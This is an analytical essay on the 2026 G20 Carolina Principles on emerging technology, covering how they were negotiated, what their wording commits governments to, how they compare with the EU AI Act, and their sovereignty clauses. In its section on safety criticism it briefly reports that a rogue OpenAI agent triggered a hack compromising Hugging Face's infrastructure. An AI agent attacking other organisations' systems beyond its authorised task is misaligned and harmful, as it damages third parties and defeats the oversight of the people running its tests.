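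The word "adequately" may matter more than "focus". If a country's consumer law covers chatbots badly, its government could say that existing law does not deal with them adequately and write a new rule without departing from the Carolina Principles. The Ministerial Statement's summary of the same principle omits the word and refers to matters that existing frameworks "cannot address", which gives that government a weaker case. Ministers adopted both versions on the same day. Negotiators may not have noticed the difference, or may not have thought it worth another round of talks.

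"Reserve" is not necessarily the wording of an earlier draft, either. Kratsios was describing principles that the working group had already finalised, so he may just have been paraphrasing them in firmer language. The timing suggests that the text was settled before the ministers met. According to Rozen and Whittington of Reuters, Kratsios told reporters on the afternoon of 1 September that China had signed. This was a day before the hosts announced the agreement, and he did not show anyone a copy. The "enormous amount of work" that Lutnick described, as quoted in The Star, was probably mostly done in the months before.

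The company heads who spoke at Chapel Hill therefore had little chance to change the wording. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called on the officials to set up safety tests for AI systems, but no principle commits governments to such tests. The principles on testing are about finding out whether a technology works and getting it to market.

A few delegations explained what they wanted. Canadian officials said before the meeting that they would argue for a balance between innovation and "public trust and safety", according to Gizmodo. The Carolina Principles refer to trust repeatedly but never use the word "safety", and the Ministerial Statement uses it once, in a phrase about comparing test data. China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called at the meeting for a fair system of global AI governance and for the United Nations to be the main channel for setting standards, Yicai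 reported, but neither document mentions the United Nations.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said after the meeting that governments should work together to prepare for risks such as attacks by rogue AI models. "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries," she told Bloomberg. The principles do not deal with rogue models. These three governments supported a text that left out some of what they had called for, which is normal in a consensus negotiation. They may still have won some arguments. Canada, for example, may well have pressed for some of the references to trust, but no source confirms it.

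### Who was in the room

Only governments that take part in a meeting can block its text, so who is invited affects what counts as consensus. South Africa could not object to any line of the Carolina Principles because the United States had excluded it from that year's G20.

South Africa's exclusion began at the sherpa stage. The Guardian Nigeria's *S'Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting* lists 19 members that attended the December 2025 meeting as well as the American hosts. Poland was the only full guest. South Africa therefore missed the drafting as well as the ministers' final session. As the previous host, it should also have belonged to the "troika" of past, present and next presidencies, which is meant to provide continuity from year to year. The Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* notes that the United States sidelined South Africa despite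 this role and left it off the official G20 website.

The G20 has no agreed procedure for suspending a member and has added only one new member, the African Union in 2023. Several members told the G20's reviewers that they wanted a formal process for considering new applicants. Hosts have more freedom to invite guests. In 2010 the members agreed to invite no more than five guest countries, at least two of them African, but later hosts have not always kept to this. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 42 countries with delegations at Johannesburg in 2025, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the G20 had become "the G100".

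Poland's status in the G20 is unclear. In his article announcing the invitation, reproduced by the G20 Research Group, Rubio wrote that Poland would "assume its rightful place in the G20". A host cannot make a country a permanent member on its own, at least under the practice the members followed with the African Union.

The Carolina Principles open with the words "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which avoid the dispute over South Africa's exclusion. A government that disapproved could support the text without appearing to accept the exclusion. It is not on record whether the drafters chose the words for this reason. The British government used similar wording when it published the Ministerial Statement, which it described as agreed by "the G20 ministers who met in North Carolina".

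Lutnick was less careful, saying, "That means we had all 20 countries agree," according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). The figure matches the number of members that attended, if the European Union and the African Union count as countries, but he may equally have taken it from the forum's name.

### When consensus fails

In a chair's statement or chair's summary, the presidency can describe the discussion without every government approving each word. The better ones make the lack of agreement clear at the start. In February 2025 the G20's *Chair's Summary 1st Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Meeting* (2025) opened by stating that members had not reached consensus on a communiqué.

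Readers can often tell how divided a meeting was from how the chair refers to the participants. "Members" suggests that everybody agreed, and "most members" that at least one did not. In another summary from 2025, the G20 chair wrote that "most members" had welcomed a report on lending by development banks, but that "members" had stressed the need for developing countries to have more say in those banks.

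A chair can name the member that disagreed. The finance ministers in Asheville, whose meeting overlapped with the one in Chapel Hill, failed to agree on a joint declaration. Bessent issued a chair's statement instead and said that all G20 members except China had agreed to it, according to the Third World Network, an advocacy group. China objected to four of the statement's 17 paragraphs (4, 10, 11 and 13).

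Within a day or so, China had refused one American text and supported another. *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (Kirton, 2026) reports that China objected to the finance draft's references to "non-market policies", a phrase often aimed at its state support for industry, and to any mention of critical minerals. Kirton suggests that Chinese officials may have been saving concessions for President Xi Jinping's meetings with Trump, or that the United States had insisted too firmly on its own wording.

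The Chapel Hill statement also covers trade and supply chains, but neither phrase is in it. Ministers there agreed to look at "policies and practices that may affect fair market competition" and to strengthen supply chains "in sectors of strategic importance". Americans can read the wording on competition as a reference to Chinese subsidies, and China can read it as a reference to American tariffs or export controls. The published text doesn't show whether China asked for these words or the hosts chose them in advance to avoid a fight. Either way, they are a good example of how a broader phrase can produce consensus where a precise one has failed.

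A chair's statement has some value. Kirton counted 41 commitments in the Asheville statement, many of which China did not dispute. But a government that dislikes a passage can later say it never agreed to that passage, and the value of a text that is not legally binding comes mostly from agreement.

In November 2025, South Africa's G20 presidency went ahead without the United States, which was boycotting the Johannesburg summit. The other negotiators agreed a draft leaders' declaration without American input. The draft referred to "climate change" despite US objections, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *G20 draft declaration defies US with 'climate change' references, source says* (2025). The leaders adopted a declaration at the summit that weekend.

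Whether this was consensus depends on whether every G20 member must agree or only those taking part. If only participants must agree, the United States gave up its veto by staying away. If every member must agree, no G20 declaration can be a consensus text without the United States, the group's largest economy. The Trump administration applied the stricter standard to Johannesburg, but its claim of consensus at Chapel Hill, where South Africa was absent, relied on counting only participants. South Africa arguably has the stronger complaint, because it did not choose its absence in 2026, while the United States chose to stay away in 2025.

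Marco Rubio hosted the G20 foreign ministers in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October 2026. He wanted them to discuss threats to shipping, energy, food supplies and supply chains. The meeting ended without a joint communiqué, according to EconoTimes' *G20 Ministers End Atlanta Talks Without Consensus on Several Security Issues* (2026), which drew on Associated Press reporting. Russia's war in Ukraine and tensions over Iran divided the ministers, and diplomats also mentioned American tariffs and China's conduct in the South China Sea. The ministers skipped the usual group photograph because European officials objected to appearing with Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said it was "very difficult to agree on a common line" with countries at war sitting at the table.

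The same host got a consensus text on technology but not on finance or foreign affairs. The difference in subject probably explains much of this. Ministers in Atlanta could hardly discuss shipping without discussing wars that involved some of their countries, but those in Chapel Hill could agree to fund research and simplify grant applications without giving up anything important.

### The unfinished Miami draft

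The leaders' declaration has to cover all these subjects. The sherpas met for their second drafting session in Washington on 29 and 30 June 2026. Two delegates told the South China Morning Post that the United States had "pressed to strip the text of language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender". It also wanted to narrow the agenda to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade", according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). One of the delegates accused the Americans of favouring their own interests over those of smaller economies. Both delegates spoke anonymously and were clearly unhappy with the host. Neither the White House nor the State Department immediately responded to the newspaper, so this account gives only one side.

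By early December the sherpas had a draft that Marat Berdyev, the Russian foreign ministry's ambassador for G20 affairs, described as advanced. RIA Novosti reported that the remaining disagreements concerned trade in particular. In the Russian newspaper Izvestia, Bazanov and Kostina's *Заключить контакт* ("Making contact", 2026) stated more bluntly that the United States wanted to rewrite the rules of world trade and legitimise Trump's tariff wars, and that other members opposed this. Berdyev presented Russia as a mediator offering solutions, a portrayal that suits Russia, but his account of where the dispute lies is believable because tariffs had already caused trouble in Atlanta.

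None of these reports mentions a disagreement over technology, but the trade dispute could still hurt the Carolina Principles. If the leaders cannot agree on a declaration, Trump could issue a chair's statement that praises the principles. The ministers' support would still stand, but the leaders would not have added theirs. The leaders could also issue a separate statement on technology. A few members have suggested standalone statements for pressing matters outside the main agenda.

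Even a successful declaration may give the Carolina Principles little space. Most members want shorter leaders' declarations, and some have proposed a limit of five pages or 5,000 words. A text of that length that also covers trade, energy and growth might have one sentence on the principles, and the sherpas would mainly have to decide which verb to use in it.

### Statements that governments join one by one

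At the AI summits, the host writes a statement, usually after consulting other governments, and a government that refuses to sign cannot stop others from signing.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The French hosts published it without the two countries' support, whereas in the G20 either country could have held out until the others changed the wording or abandoned the statement.

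This method lets a host keep stronger language, but everyone can see which governments did not sign. Much of the press coverage of Paris was about the two refusals rather than what the other governments had agreed. A host that wants to avoid public refusals has a reason to soften the text before anyone signs, much as a G20 presidency does.

The United States and China both endorsed the closing declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Their agreement at Chapel Hill that September was their second on a non-binding technology text within seven months. Either country could have declined to endorse the New Delhi declaration without preventing others from adopting it, but an objection from China at Chapel Hill would have left the United States with another chair's statement instead of an agreed text.

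## What the Carolina Principles ask governments to do

By a rough count, only ten of the 24 Carolina Principles deal with regulation, although news reports presented the whole set as an agreement on light regulation. The rest mostly ask governments to pay for research, build facilities, buy new products, train people and share knowledge. The G20 text groups the principles by the usual stages of a technology's development, from the laboratory through testing to everyday use. It numbers them within each group, so II.1 is the first principle on testing.

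The preamble justifies this order on the grounds that governments face the same questions with each new technology, such as how to attract investment and win public trust, and so should learn from how older technologies developed under older rules. The ministers did not say which older technologies they had in mind, although the lessons from cars, medicines and nuclear power would be rather different.

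### Research

The first group starts with public investment in foundational research, which explores basic questions before there is a product in mind. Governments would also combine public money with private and venture capital at every "technology readiness level" (I.2). These levels form a nine-step scale, first devised at NASA, from a basic idea to a system proven in normal use. A new battery that works in the laboratory might still be too risky for a bank and too practical for a science grant. Mixed funding could pay for its further development.

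Under other research principles, governments would provide facilities and data, simplify grant applications and reports, and consult companies and academics about what to fund. Governments would also set up "lab-to-market pipelines" linking researchers with small firms and investors. Most governments already have programmes of this kind, so few would object to valuing research mainly for the products it leads to, though a physicist might.

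The most unusual principle in the group is the last (I.7), on sharing intermediate results from stopped projects. Researchers seldom publish failures, so another team may spend years repeating one. But companies often treat such results as trade secrets, and the principle does not override intellectual property law, so it may mostly affect publicly funded work.

### Testing and commercialisation

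Principle II.1 asks governments to provide regulatory sandboxes and "experimental exemptions", which release a company from particular rules for the length of a test. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision and within limits, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened one of the first in 2016.

An aviation authority might, for example, let a company fly delivery drones beyond the pilot's sight over one rural district for six months and require a report on every accident. Under II.4, the government would then use what it learned to write or revise the general rules. A sandbox does not have to lead to deregulation. If the drones kept hitting power lines, the rules could become stricter than before.

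Results-based funding (II.2) pays for an achievement, whereas an ordinary grant pays for the work whether or not it succeeds. In 2005 the American defence research agency DARPA paid $2 million to a Stanford University team whose driverless car finished a desert course fastest. This method suits measurable goals. It is less useful when nobody knows what a breakthrough would look like, and small teams may be unable to cover their costs until they win.

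Governments would also support real-world test sites, speed up permits for pilot projects and publish guidelines for early users. Through public procurement (II.7), they could become a new product's first large customer, as when a public hospital system buys scanning software that private clinics consider unproven. The group's last principle covers services that connect researchers with companies.

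### Adoption and regulation

The third group contains the principles that drew most of the attention. Under sector-specific regulation (III.1), the rules for an activity also cover the new technology used in it. Medical device law would apply to software that diagnoses cancer, and banking law to software that approves loans. Governments would write new rules for novel matters that existing law does not adequately address (III.2), and would give companies a clear and stable route to compliance (III.3).

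A performance-based standard (III.4) sets the result that a product must achieve and lets the manufacturer choose the method. For example, it might require a car to stop within 40 metres without requiring disc brakes, which leaves the manufacturer free to develop better brakes. Such a standard needs a reliable test, which is easy to devise for stopping distance but much harder for a chatbot's honesty.

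Principle III.5 asks governments to update rules that no longer suit the technology in use. Officials could relax an outdated requirement or strengthen one that has become too weak. Principle III.6 concerns opportunity cost, meaning the benefits lost when a country adopts a technology late or not at all. If an approval process keeps tumour-detecting software out of hospitals for two years, it protects patients from the software's errors but also leaves some tumours undetected, and officials would have to consider both effects.

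The remaining three principles are on infrastructure, digital skills, and voluntary international cooperation.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

The political science paper *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three measures for comparing how much different texts commit governments to. Obligation is how strongly a commitment legally binds states. Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states have given to third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

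The three measures can vary independently. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. Abbott and colleagues rate the Group of 7 low on all three, and the Carolina Principles belong in the same category, but the individual principles differ, mainly in precision.

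| Principle | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler research grants (I.4) | Low, with no "where appropriate" | Medium: anyone can compare old and new forms | None |
| Sandboxes and exemptions (II.1) | Low, with several qualifiers | Medium: names a specific tool | None; national regulators supervise the tests |
| Existing sector rules (III.1) | Low, "where appropriate" | Low: does not say when sector rules are enough | None; national agencies apply the rules |
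| New rules only for gaps (III.2) | Low, with no "where appropriate" | Low to medium: gives a test but no way to apply it | None |
| Cost of delayed adoption (III.6) | Low, with no "where appropriate" | Medium on what to consider, low on what to decide | None |

All 24 principles follow the words "We aim to", which commit governments to no date, budget or minimum effort. Four of them also contain "where appropriate". The sandbox principle is one of these four, and it applies only to "select" rules and only "as permitted under applicable legal frameworks". A government without a sandbox could say that it is still aiming for one, that a sandbox would not be appropriate in its country, or that its law does not allow one.

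The phrase "where appropriate" matters more in the principle on sector rules. Without it, ministers would have supported using existing rules for every new technology, including those the rules regulate badly. Principle III.2 does not need the phrase because "adequately" allows similar exceptions.

National courts routinely interpret vague wording. American judges, for example, have turned a ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade" into a detailed body of competition law. The Carolina Principles have no judges to interpret them, nor even an office to collect reports, whereas the OECD monitors how governments follow its AI Recommendation. Abbott and colleagues point out that governments can usually interpret for themselves the vague international norms meant to guide their conduct. If the United States says that a foreign law duplicates existing protections, for example, the foreign government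 can disagree.

A non-binding text can be precise. Abbott and colleagues cite Agenda 21, the action plan that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, as a remarkably precise example. G20 ministers could have aimed to open at least one sandbox each by the end of 2027, and no one could have sued them for missing the date. They chose not to be so specific, probably because missing it would have been embarrassing.

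Vague wording can still influence a government that wants to follow it. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A "drive slowly" sign may bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 would not slow them at all. Similarly, a minister who already dislikes regulation might apply III.2 more strictly than its wording requires.

### Three hypothetical governments

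Suppose Mexico sets up an AI regulator. If the new body tests AI models and advises the existing health and finance regulators, it fits the principles well, because Principle III.1 is about applying existing rules, which a new agency can do. If it took over all medical software from the health regulator, that would not conflict with the wording either, but Mexico would give up the "domain expertise" that the principle cites as a reason for using sector rules. Mexico could answer that the health regulator lacked the necessary engineers.

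A hypothetical general AI law in India might have two main parts. One bans discrimination by lending software, although banking law already bans discrimination in lending. The other makes developers of the most powerful models test whether those models can carry out cyberattacks, which this example assumes no existing Indian law requires. The first part conflicts with III.2 because it duplicates an existing protection, unless India can show that the banking law works badly for software. The second part fills a gap. III.2 therefore doesn't rule out general laws, but applying it means checking each provision separately.

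In the last example, Argentina does nothing about AI, so it departs from the Carolina Principles further than Mexico or India does. Every principle begins with something for governments to do, such as invest, streamline, review or support. A newspaper might well still call Argentina a model follower of the principles for passing no AI law and creating no regulator. Existing law would still apply to AI there, as III.1 suggests, but nobody would clarify it, update it or build test facilities.

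Even so, it would be hard to show that Argentina had broken its word. The principles set no deadline, and few governments do nothing, because most already fund some research and train some workers. Argentina could also point to the ministers' call for each member to develop its own policies, although that call suggests that each should have some.

### The EU's AI Act as a real case

The European Union has a general AI law and an AI regulator. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, bans a short list of practices and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The EU already had this law when it supported the Carolina Principles, so it either saw no conflict between the two or did not consider a conflict reason enough to withhold support.

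The AI Act is most clearly in tension with III.2. EU law already covered discrimination and personal data before the Act, so a critic could call some of the high-risk rules duplication. EU officials could reply that a ban on discrimination helps applicants only after they are rejected, while the Act requires checks before an employer uses hiring software. Both positions are reasonable, and the word "adequately" does not settle the question. The principle also refers to "any new regulation", but the EU adopted the Act two years before the Chapel Hill meeting.

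The EU went further than the principles on sandboxes, at least on paper. The AI Act originally required every member state to set up at least one by 2 August 2026, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A year before that deadline, only Spain had one running and 16 member states had announced no plans, according to European Parliament research service figures cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). The EU has since moved the deadline to August 2027. Even a binding deadline did not produce many sandboxes on time, so it is hard to expect much from the principles' "aim to" and "where appropriate".

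The Act also comes fairly close to the principle on performance-based standards. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, and technical standards help companies meet them. The European Commission describes these standards as voluntary but decisive for legal certainty. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for the standards, missed the requested deadline of August 2025. This was one reason for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that the European Parliament passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Most duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028.

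These delays are consistent with III.5, because the EU reviewed a law that was not ready to work and adjusted it. But they fit poorly with III.3, which asks for rules that stay "clear, stable" and predictable. A company that prepared for the 2026 deadline spent money early on duties that its slower competitors can now postpone. The EU did keep the original date for transparency duties on systems that interact directly with people, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

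CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes how the same amendments gave the EU's AI Office more power, including to carry out on-site inspections and impose fines. The EU was strengthening a specialised AI regulator in the summer before it joined the consensus at Chapel Hill. The principles did not prevent this and do not oblige the EU to reverse it.

Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reports that Elon Musk told the Chapel Hill meeting that new things "must be default legal" and that in the EU they are generally "default illegal". This exaggerates the AI Act, which sets few or no special duties for most AI systems. The Carolina Principles do not contain Musk's rule. Virkkunen of the European Commission said that Europe regulates in advance, while American rules often come through court cases. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*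 reports that she thought the differences in practice were "not so big". The principles allow governments to regulate in advance or through court cases.

Overall, the AI Act is compatible with the Carolina Principles as ministers wrote them, though it arguably has a problem with duplication. It is much less compatible with the speeches at the meeting.

### What changed between 2019 and 2026

Only the second half of the 2019 G20 AI Principles is advice to governments. The first half is for "AI actors", the people and organisations that develop or use AI.

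| Subject | G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Carolina Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI actors should respect human rights, the rule of law and democratic values | The preamble upholds members' commitments to "fundamental freedoms" |
| Transparency | People should be able to understand and challenge an AI system's decisions | Research grants, public procurement and regulation should be transparent |
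| Robustness | AI systems should work safely even under foreseeable misuse | Governments should enable secure, reliable and trustworthy deployment |
| Accountability | AI actors answer for how their systems work | Governments should ensure accountability in research funding |
| Investment and adoption | Governments should consider investing in research and testing | The main subject of all three groups |

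The Carolina Principles and the G20 text of 2019 both use the words "transparency" and "accountability", but apply them to different people. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, the G20 text supports giving that person enough information to challenge the decision. The Carolina Principles contain nothing similar, so the applicant would have to rely on existing banking or data protection law, which III.1 asks governments to apply. Whether that law helps depends on the country.

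Much of the 2026 text expands the second half of the 2019 principles, which advised governments to invest public money in research, provide controlled environments for testing AI, and review existing rules. The 2019 ministerial statement also mentioned regulatory sandboxes. The more original parts of the 2026 text are the novelty test for new regulation and the provisions on losses from delayed adoption and on sharing results from abandoned projects.

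At their 2020 meeting, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, ministers supported both halves of the older principles, not just the first, and wrote that "we each commit to advance" them, in accordance with national priorities. Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers Agree to Realize Digital Technologies* includes the text. "Commit" is firmer than "aim to", so on paper G20 governments have made a stronger political promise on human rights and safe AI than on sandboxes. However, several of those governments have changed since then, and their successors may care less about it.

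The Ministerial Statement from Chapel Hill acknowledges the 2019 principles and uses the terms "trustworthy", "human-centric" and "risk-based". The first two come from the 2019 text, which used "human-centered" rather than "human-centric". The EU usually describes its AI Act as "risk-based", although the 2019 principles also asked AI actors to manage risks systematically. Of the three terms, only "trustworthy" appears in the Carolina Principles. In 2019, five principles explained what trustworthy AI required. The 2026 G20 statement does not define the term, so readers have to look to the earlier text for its meaning.

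### Skills and the company compact

Under the AI Prosperity Objectives, ministers would support AI training for students, teachers, apprentices and public employees, with help from companies and universities. Students would get access to powerful computers for research, and some training programmes could come with a promise of a job at the end. The objectives also encourage clear communication about how employers are introducing AI.

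The Carolina Principles focus on preparing workers for new jobs and do much less for people who lose their jobs. The 2019 principles recommended support for workers displaced by AI and "social dialogue", which usually means talks between employers, unions and governments, but the Prosperity Objectives include neither. Retraining helps some displaced workers, but it does not replace their income while they look for work.

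The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), the companion text for companies, is a short form with a blank for the name of the company or institution, which "pledges to put workers at the heart" of the change that AI brings. The signatory promises to invest voluntarily in training. The form specifies no amount of money, number of workers or date, so a company that already trains its staff could probably sign it without changing anything. It may still be useful as publicity for companies that want to do more, or as a promise their employees can cite to them.

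### The case for a shared method

Kratsios of the White House argued that governments "do not need to approach each innovation in isolation", according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). A transport ministry dealing with delivery drones and a health ministry dealing with diagnostic software both have to decide how to test a product, which existing rules cover it and whether it needs new ones. If they follow the same steps, one can learn from the other. Small governments with few specialists would probably benefit most from this.

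In *U.S. Chamber Welcomes G20 Ministerial Focus on Innovation and Prosperity* (2026), Neil Bradley of the US Chamber of Commerce praised the ministers' focus on growth and called for "sensible regulatory frameworks". Lutnick said the ministers' statement would give entrepreneurs the confidence to invest, according to MeriTalk. But entrepreneurs would need more than a shared vocabulary to be confident. A company that completes a sandbox trial in Japan gets no right to sell in Brazil, and the principles don't call for Brazil to accept the Japanese results.

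Kratsios also said that the principles fit "any novel development" and "any legal system", as quoted in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). This breadth made agreement easier but limits how much guidance officials can get from the principles on any one technology. The three stages suit a drug or a drone, which a company develops, tests and then sells. They suit a general-purpose AI model less well, because its developer may keep changing it after releasing it to millions of people for hundreds of different uses, so testing and adoption happen at the same time.

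The method is still a sensible checklist. It is good practice in any ministry to check whether an existing law covers a problem before writing a new one, and to run a trial first. The principles are most useful for technologies that resemble earlier ones.

### The case that they neglect safety

The principles never mention safety, though four of them refer to risk. According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), the principles shift the work of regulating AI onto existing agencies that are poorly equipped for autonomous systems, and the wider agreement sidesteps automated threats, data centres' energy use and intellectual property disputes. The criticism about intellectual property is overstated, because the Ministerial Statement has a whole pillar on it, although it leaves the hard copyright questions to each country. The criticism about agencies is more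 convincing, because a medicines regulator can judge whether an AI model gives good medical advice but has no particular reason to check whether the same model can break into a power company's computers.

Some of the wording also favours speed. The principles call for officials to consider the downsides of adopting a technology too late, but not those of adopting it too early. Principle II.5 supports faster permits for pilot projects on the grounds that supervised environments "carry lower risk". This is usually true of drones in a fenced field, but it is less certain for AI. Shortly before the meeting, a rogue OpenAI agent triggered a hack that compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Insurance Journal reports that the incident added to concerns about how closely AI companies monitor tests of their products.

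The lack of a principle on testing powerful models is more striking because members were already working on safety checks at home. The Trump administration has a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models before release, with government access for up to 30 days. Sam Altman confirmed to Axios that officials had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model. Virkkunen said the EU was preparing its own framework for testing models before release and discussing the subject with its G7 partners.

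Defenders of the principles can reasonably reply that the text covers all emerging technologies, so it could not be expected to address every danger of one of them, and that the 2019 principles on safe and robust AI still stand. The text also leaves governments free to act. III.2 allows new rules for novel matters that existing law may not adequately address, and an AI agent that attacks other companies' systems on its own is a very clear example.

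In Chapel Hill, Jensen Huang advised favouring rules for demonstrated harms over rules for hypothetical risks. Ministers did not adopt his advice, although TechRepublic describes the principles as taking that approach. A government can require safety tests before anything has gone wrong and still follow the Carolina Principles, but the critics are right that the principles do not encourage it to do so.

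## What sovereignty clauses say and what they change

A sovereignty clause says that governance remains each state's decision, or that others must respect a state's sovereignty. The Carolina Principles and several other texts on AI contain one. Governments use the word "sovereignty" in two senses, and a country can have a lot of sovereignty in one sense and very little in the other.

### Legal authority and practical control

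In law, sovereignty is a state's authority to make and enforce rules in its own territory. Article 2 of the UN Charter, the United Nations' founding treaty, bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. Indonesia therefore has the same legal authority over AI in Indonesia as the United States has over AI in America, even though nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

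Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. States have a separate duty under customary law not to intervene in each other's affairs. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ explained that a state breaks this duty when it uses coercion over something another state is free to decide, such as its economic system. Criticising another state's AI law does not break the duty, because criticism is not coercion.

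The ICJ's predecessor advised in 1923 that the line between domestic and international matters depends on how international relations develop, including which obligations a state has accepted. A country that has signed a trade treaty covering data can no longer claim that its data rules are a purely domestic matter. In another 1923 case, about the Kiel Canal, the same court held that the power to make treaties is itself an attribute of sovereignty.

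The other meaning is practical control over the technology, data and computing that a country depends on. Politicians who talk about "digital sovereignty" usually mean this. Suppose Argentina's public hospitals use diagnostic software that runs on a foreign company's servers abroad. Argentina can regulate the software, fine the company or ban the product. But if the company switches off the service, no Argentine law can make the software work again. Argentina would need its own data centres, engineers and models, or at least a choice of suppliers.

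A policy can increase one kind of sovereignty and reduce the other. Estonia gave up some of its legal authority over AI when the European Union passed the AI Act, but a bloc of 27 countries has far more influence over a foreign supplier than Estonia would have alone.

### The Carolina clause, word by word

The sovereignty clause is the last sentence of the preamble, just before the G20 ministers declare their support for the principles. In it, they "call on members" to develop their own policies and to preserve national sovereignty in governing emerging technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions".

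In diplomatic usage, "call on" is a fairly strong way to urge action, stronger than "encourage" or "invite". The principles use "We aim to", which only describes the ministers' own intentions. The ministers therefore use their strongest verb to urge members to keep their authority, not to build sandboxes or simplify grant forms. The difference is one of emphasis, since the ministers are in effect calling on their own governments.

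"Preserve" is unusual because other texts on AI use "respect", which is mainly about how governments treat other countries' sovereignty. Suppose the United States threatened Brazil with tariffs unless it dropped an AI law. If the United States had promised to respect sovereignty, Brazil would have an obvious complaint. Under the Carolina wording, Brazil could say that keeping its law was what the ministers had asked for, but it would have to argue separately that they had also asked the United States to hold back. That reading is less natural, but it is possible because the ministers wrote "national sovereignty" and not "their national sovereignty".

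The clause refers to sovereignty "in the governance of" technologies, so it uses the word in its legal sense. A government could buy all its AI from abroad and still preserve its sovereignty in this sense, as long as it kept the power to regulate what it bought. The practical sense appears only briefly, in the last of the 24 principles, where the ministers support "domestic technological capabilities".

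The ministers chose the narrow word "discussions" over "negotiations", "agreements" or "institutions", and a government that opposes an international AI agency can point to that choice. But the rest of the document makes it hard to argue that they approved only of talking. They also promote technology partnerships and international standards, and the Ministerial Statement calls for "international collaboration" on weaknesses in supply chains. Nor does the clause forbid binding agreements, since a government that freely joined an AI treaty would be exercising its sovereignty.

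The word "national" does not fit two G20 members well, the European Union and the African Union, because they are not nations. A French minister could not use the clause to exempt France from the AI Act, because the EU's treaties require France to apply it. The clause is workable only if it means that each member makes policy at whatever level holds the legal power, which for AI in Europe is largely the EU.

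In the Ministerial Statement, ministers want "our own sovereign policy frameworks" to be "informed by" the principles. This wording is weaker than "based on" or "consistent with", because a ministry could study the principles carefully, reject half of them, and still have a framework informed by them. "Sovereign" adds emphasis but little content here, since it means almost the same thing as "own".

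### Six kinds of clause

Governments can defer to national authority without using the word "sovereignty". In March 2024 the United States introduced resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the Assembly adopted without a vote, according to the United Nations. That July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which China had introduced. Neither resolution contains the word, but two years later both countries supported a G20 text that does.

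The word "sovereignty" is more prominent in the BRICS leaders' July 2025 statement on AI, which has a heading on "digital sovereignty". It also appears in the New Delhi declaration from the 2026 AI Impact Summit, which 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation uses it in a paragraph on data. The Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technologies, is relevant mostly because of a clause that the Compact's opponents failed to add.

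| Kind of clause | Example | Texts without one |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to regulate | BRICS: countries may "establish their own regulatory frameworks" | Resolution 78/311; New Delhi, which mentions sovereignty only in general terms |
| National circumstances | Resolution 78/311: "in line with their national circumstances and priorities" | New Delhi |
| Consistency with domestic law | New Delhi: "while respecting national laws" | Resolution 78/311 |
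| Non-interference | Rejected UN amendment: the UN "shall not intervene" in domestic matters | Carolina Principles, both resolutions, Global Digital Compact, BRICS, New Delhi |
| Control of data | UNESCO: "national sovereignty must be respected in the use of data" | Carolina Principles, both resolutions, New Delhi |
| Exclusion of military uses | Resolution 78/265: "in the non-military domain" | Carolina Principles, New Delhi |

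A clause can assert countries' authority to regulate or merely assume it. BRICS leaders "firmly support the right" of all countries to set their own rules. In resolution 78/265, the Assembly encourages states to promote trustworthy AI while following their "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches", which assumes that those approaches differ. The resolution also has language favoring convergence, on preventing fragmented governance and making safeguards work across borders. The Carolina Principles contain no comparable call.

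A clause's position affects how much of the text it limits. In resolution 78/265, the reference to national approaches covers one long paragraph of recommendations. The preceding paragraph calls on all states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law, with no exception for national circumstances. The Carolina clause is in the preamble, so a government can invoke it against any of the 24 principles.

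References to national circumstances usually loosen a commitment. The phrase "unique national circumstances" in the Carolina Principles, for example, mostly gives leeway to the country applying them. But such references can also protect the weaker party. In resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly asks richer countries to share training and technology "with full consideration of developing countries' national needs", so a donor that offered only what suited its own companies would be ignoring the request.

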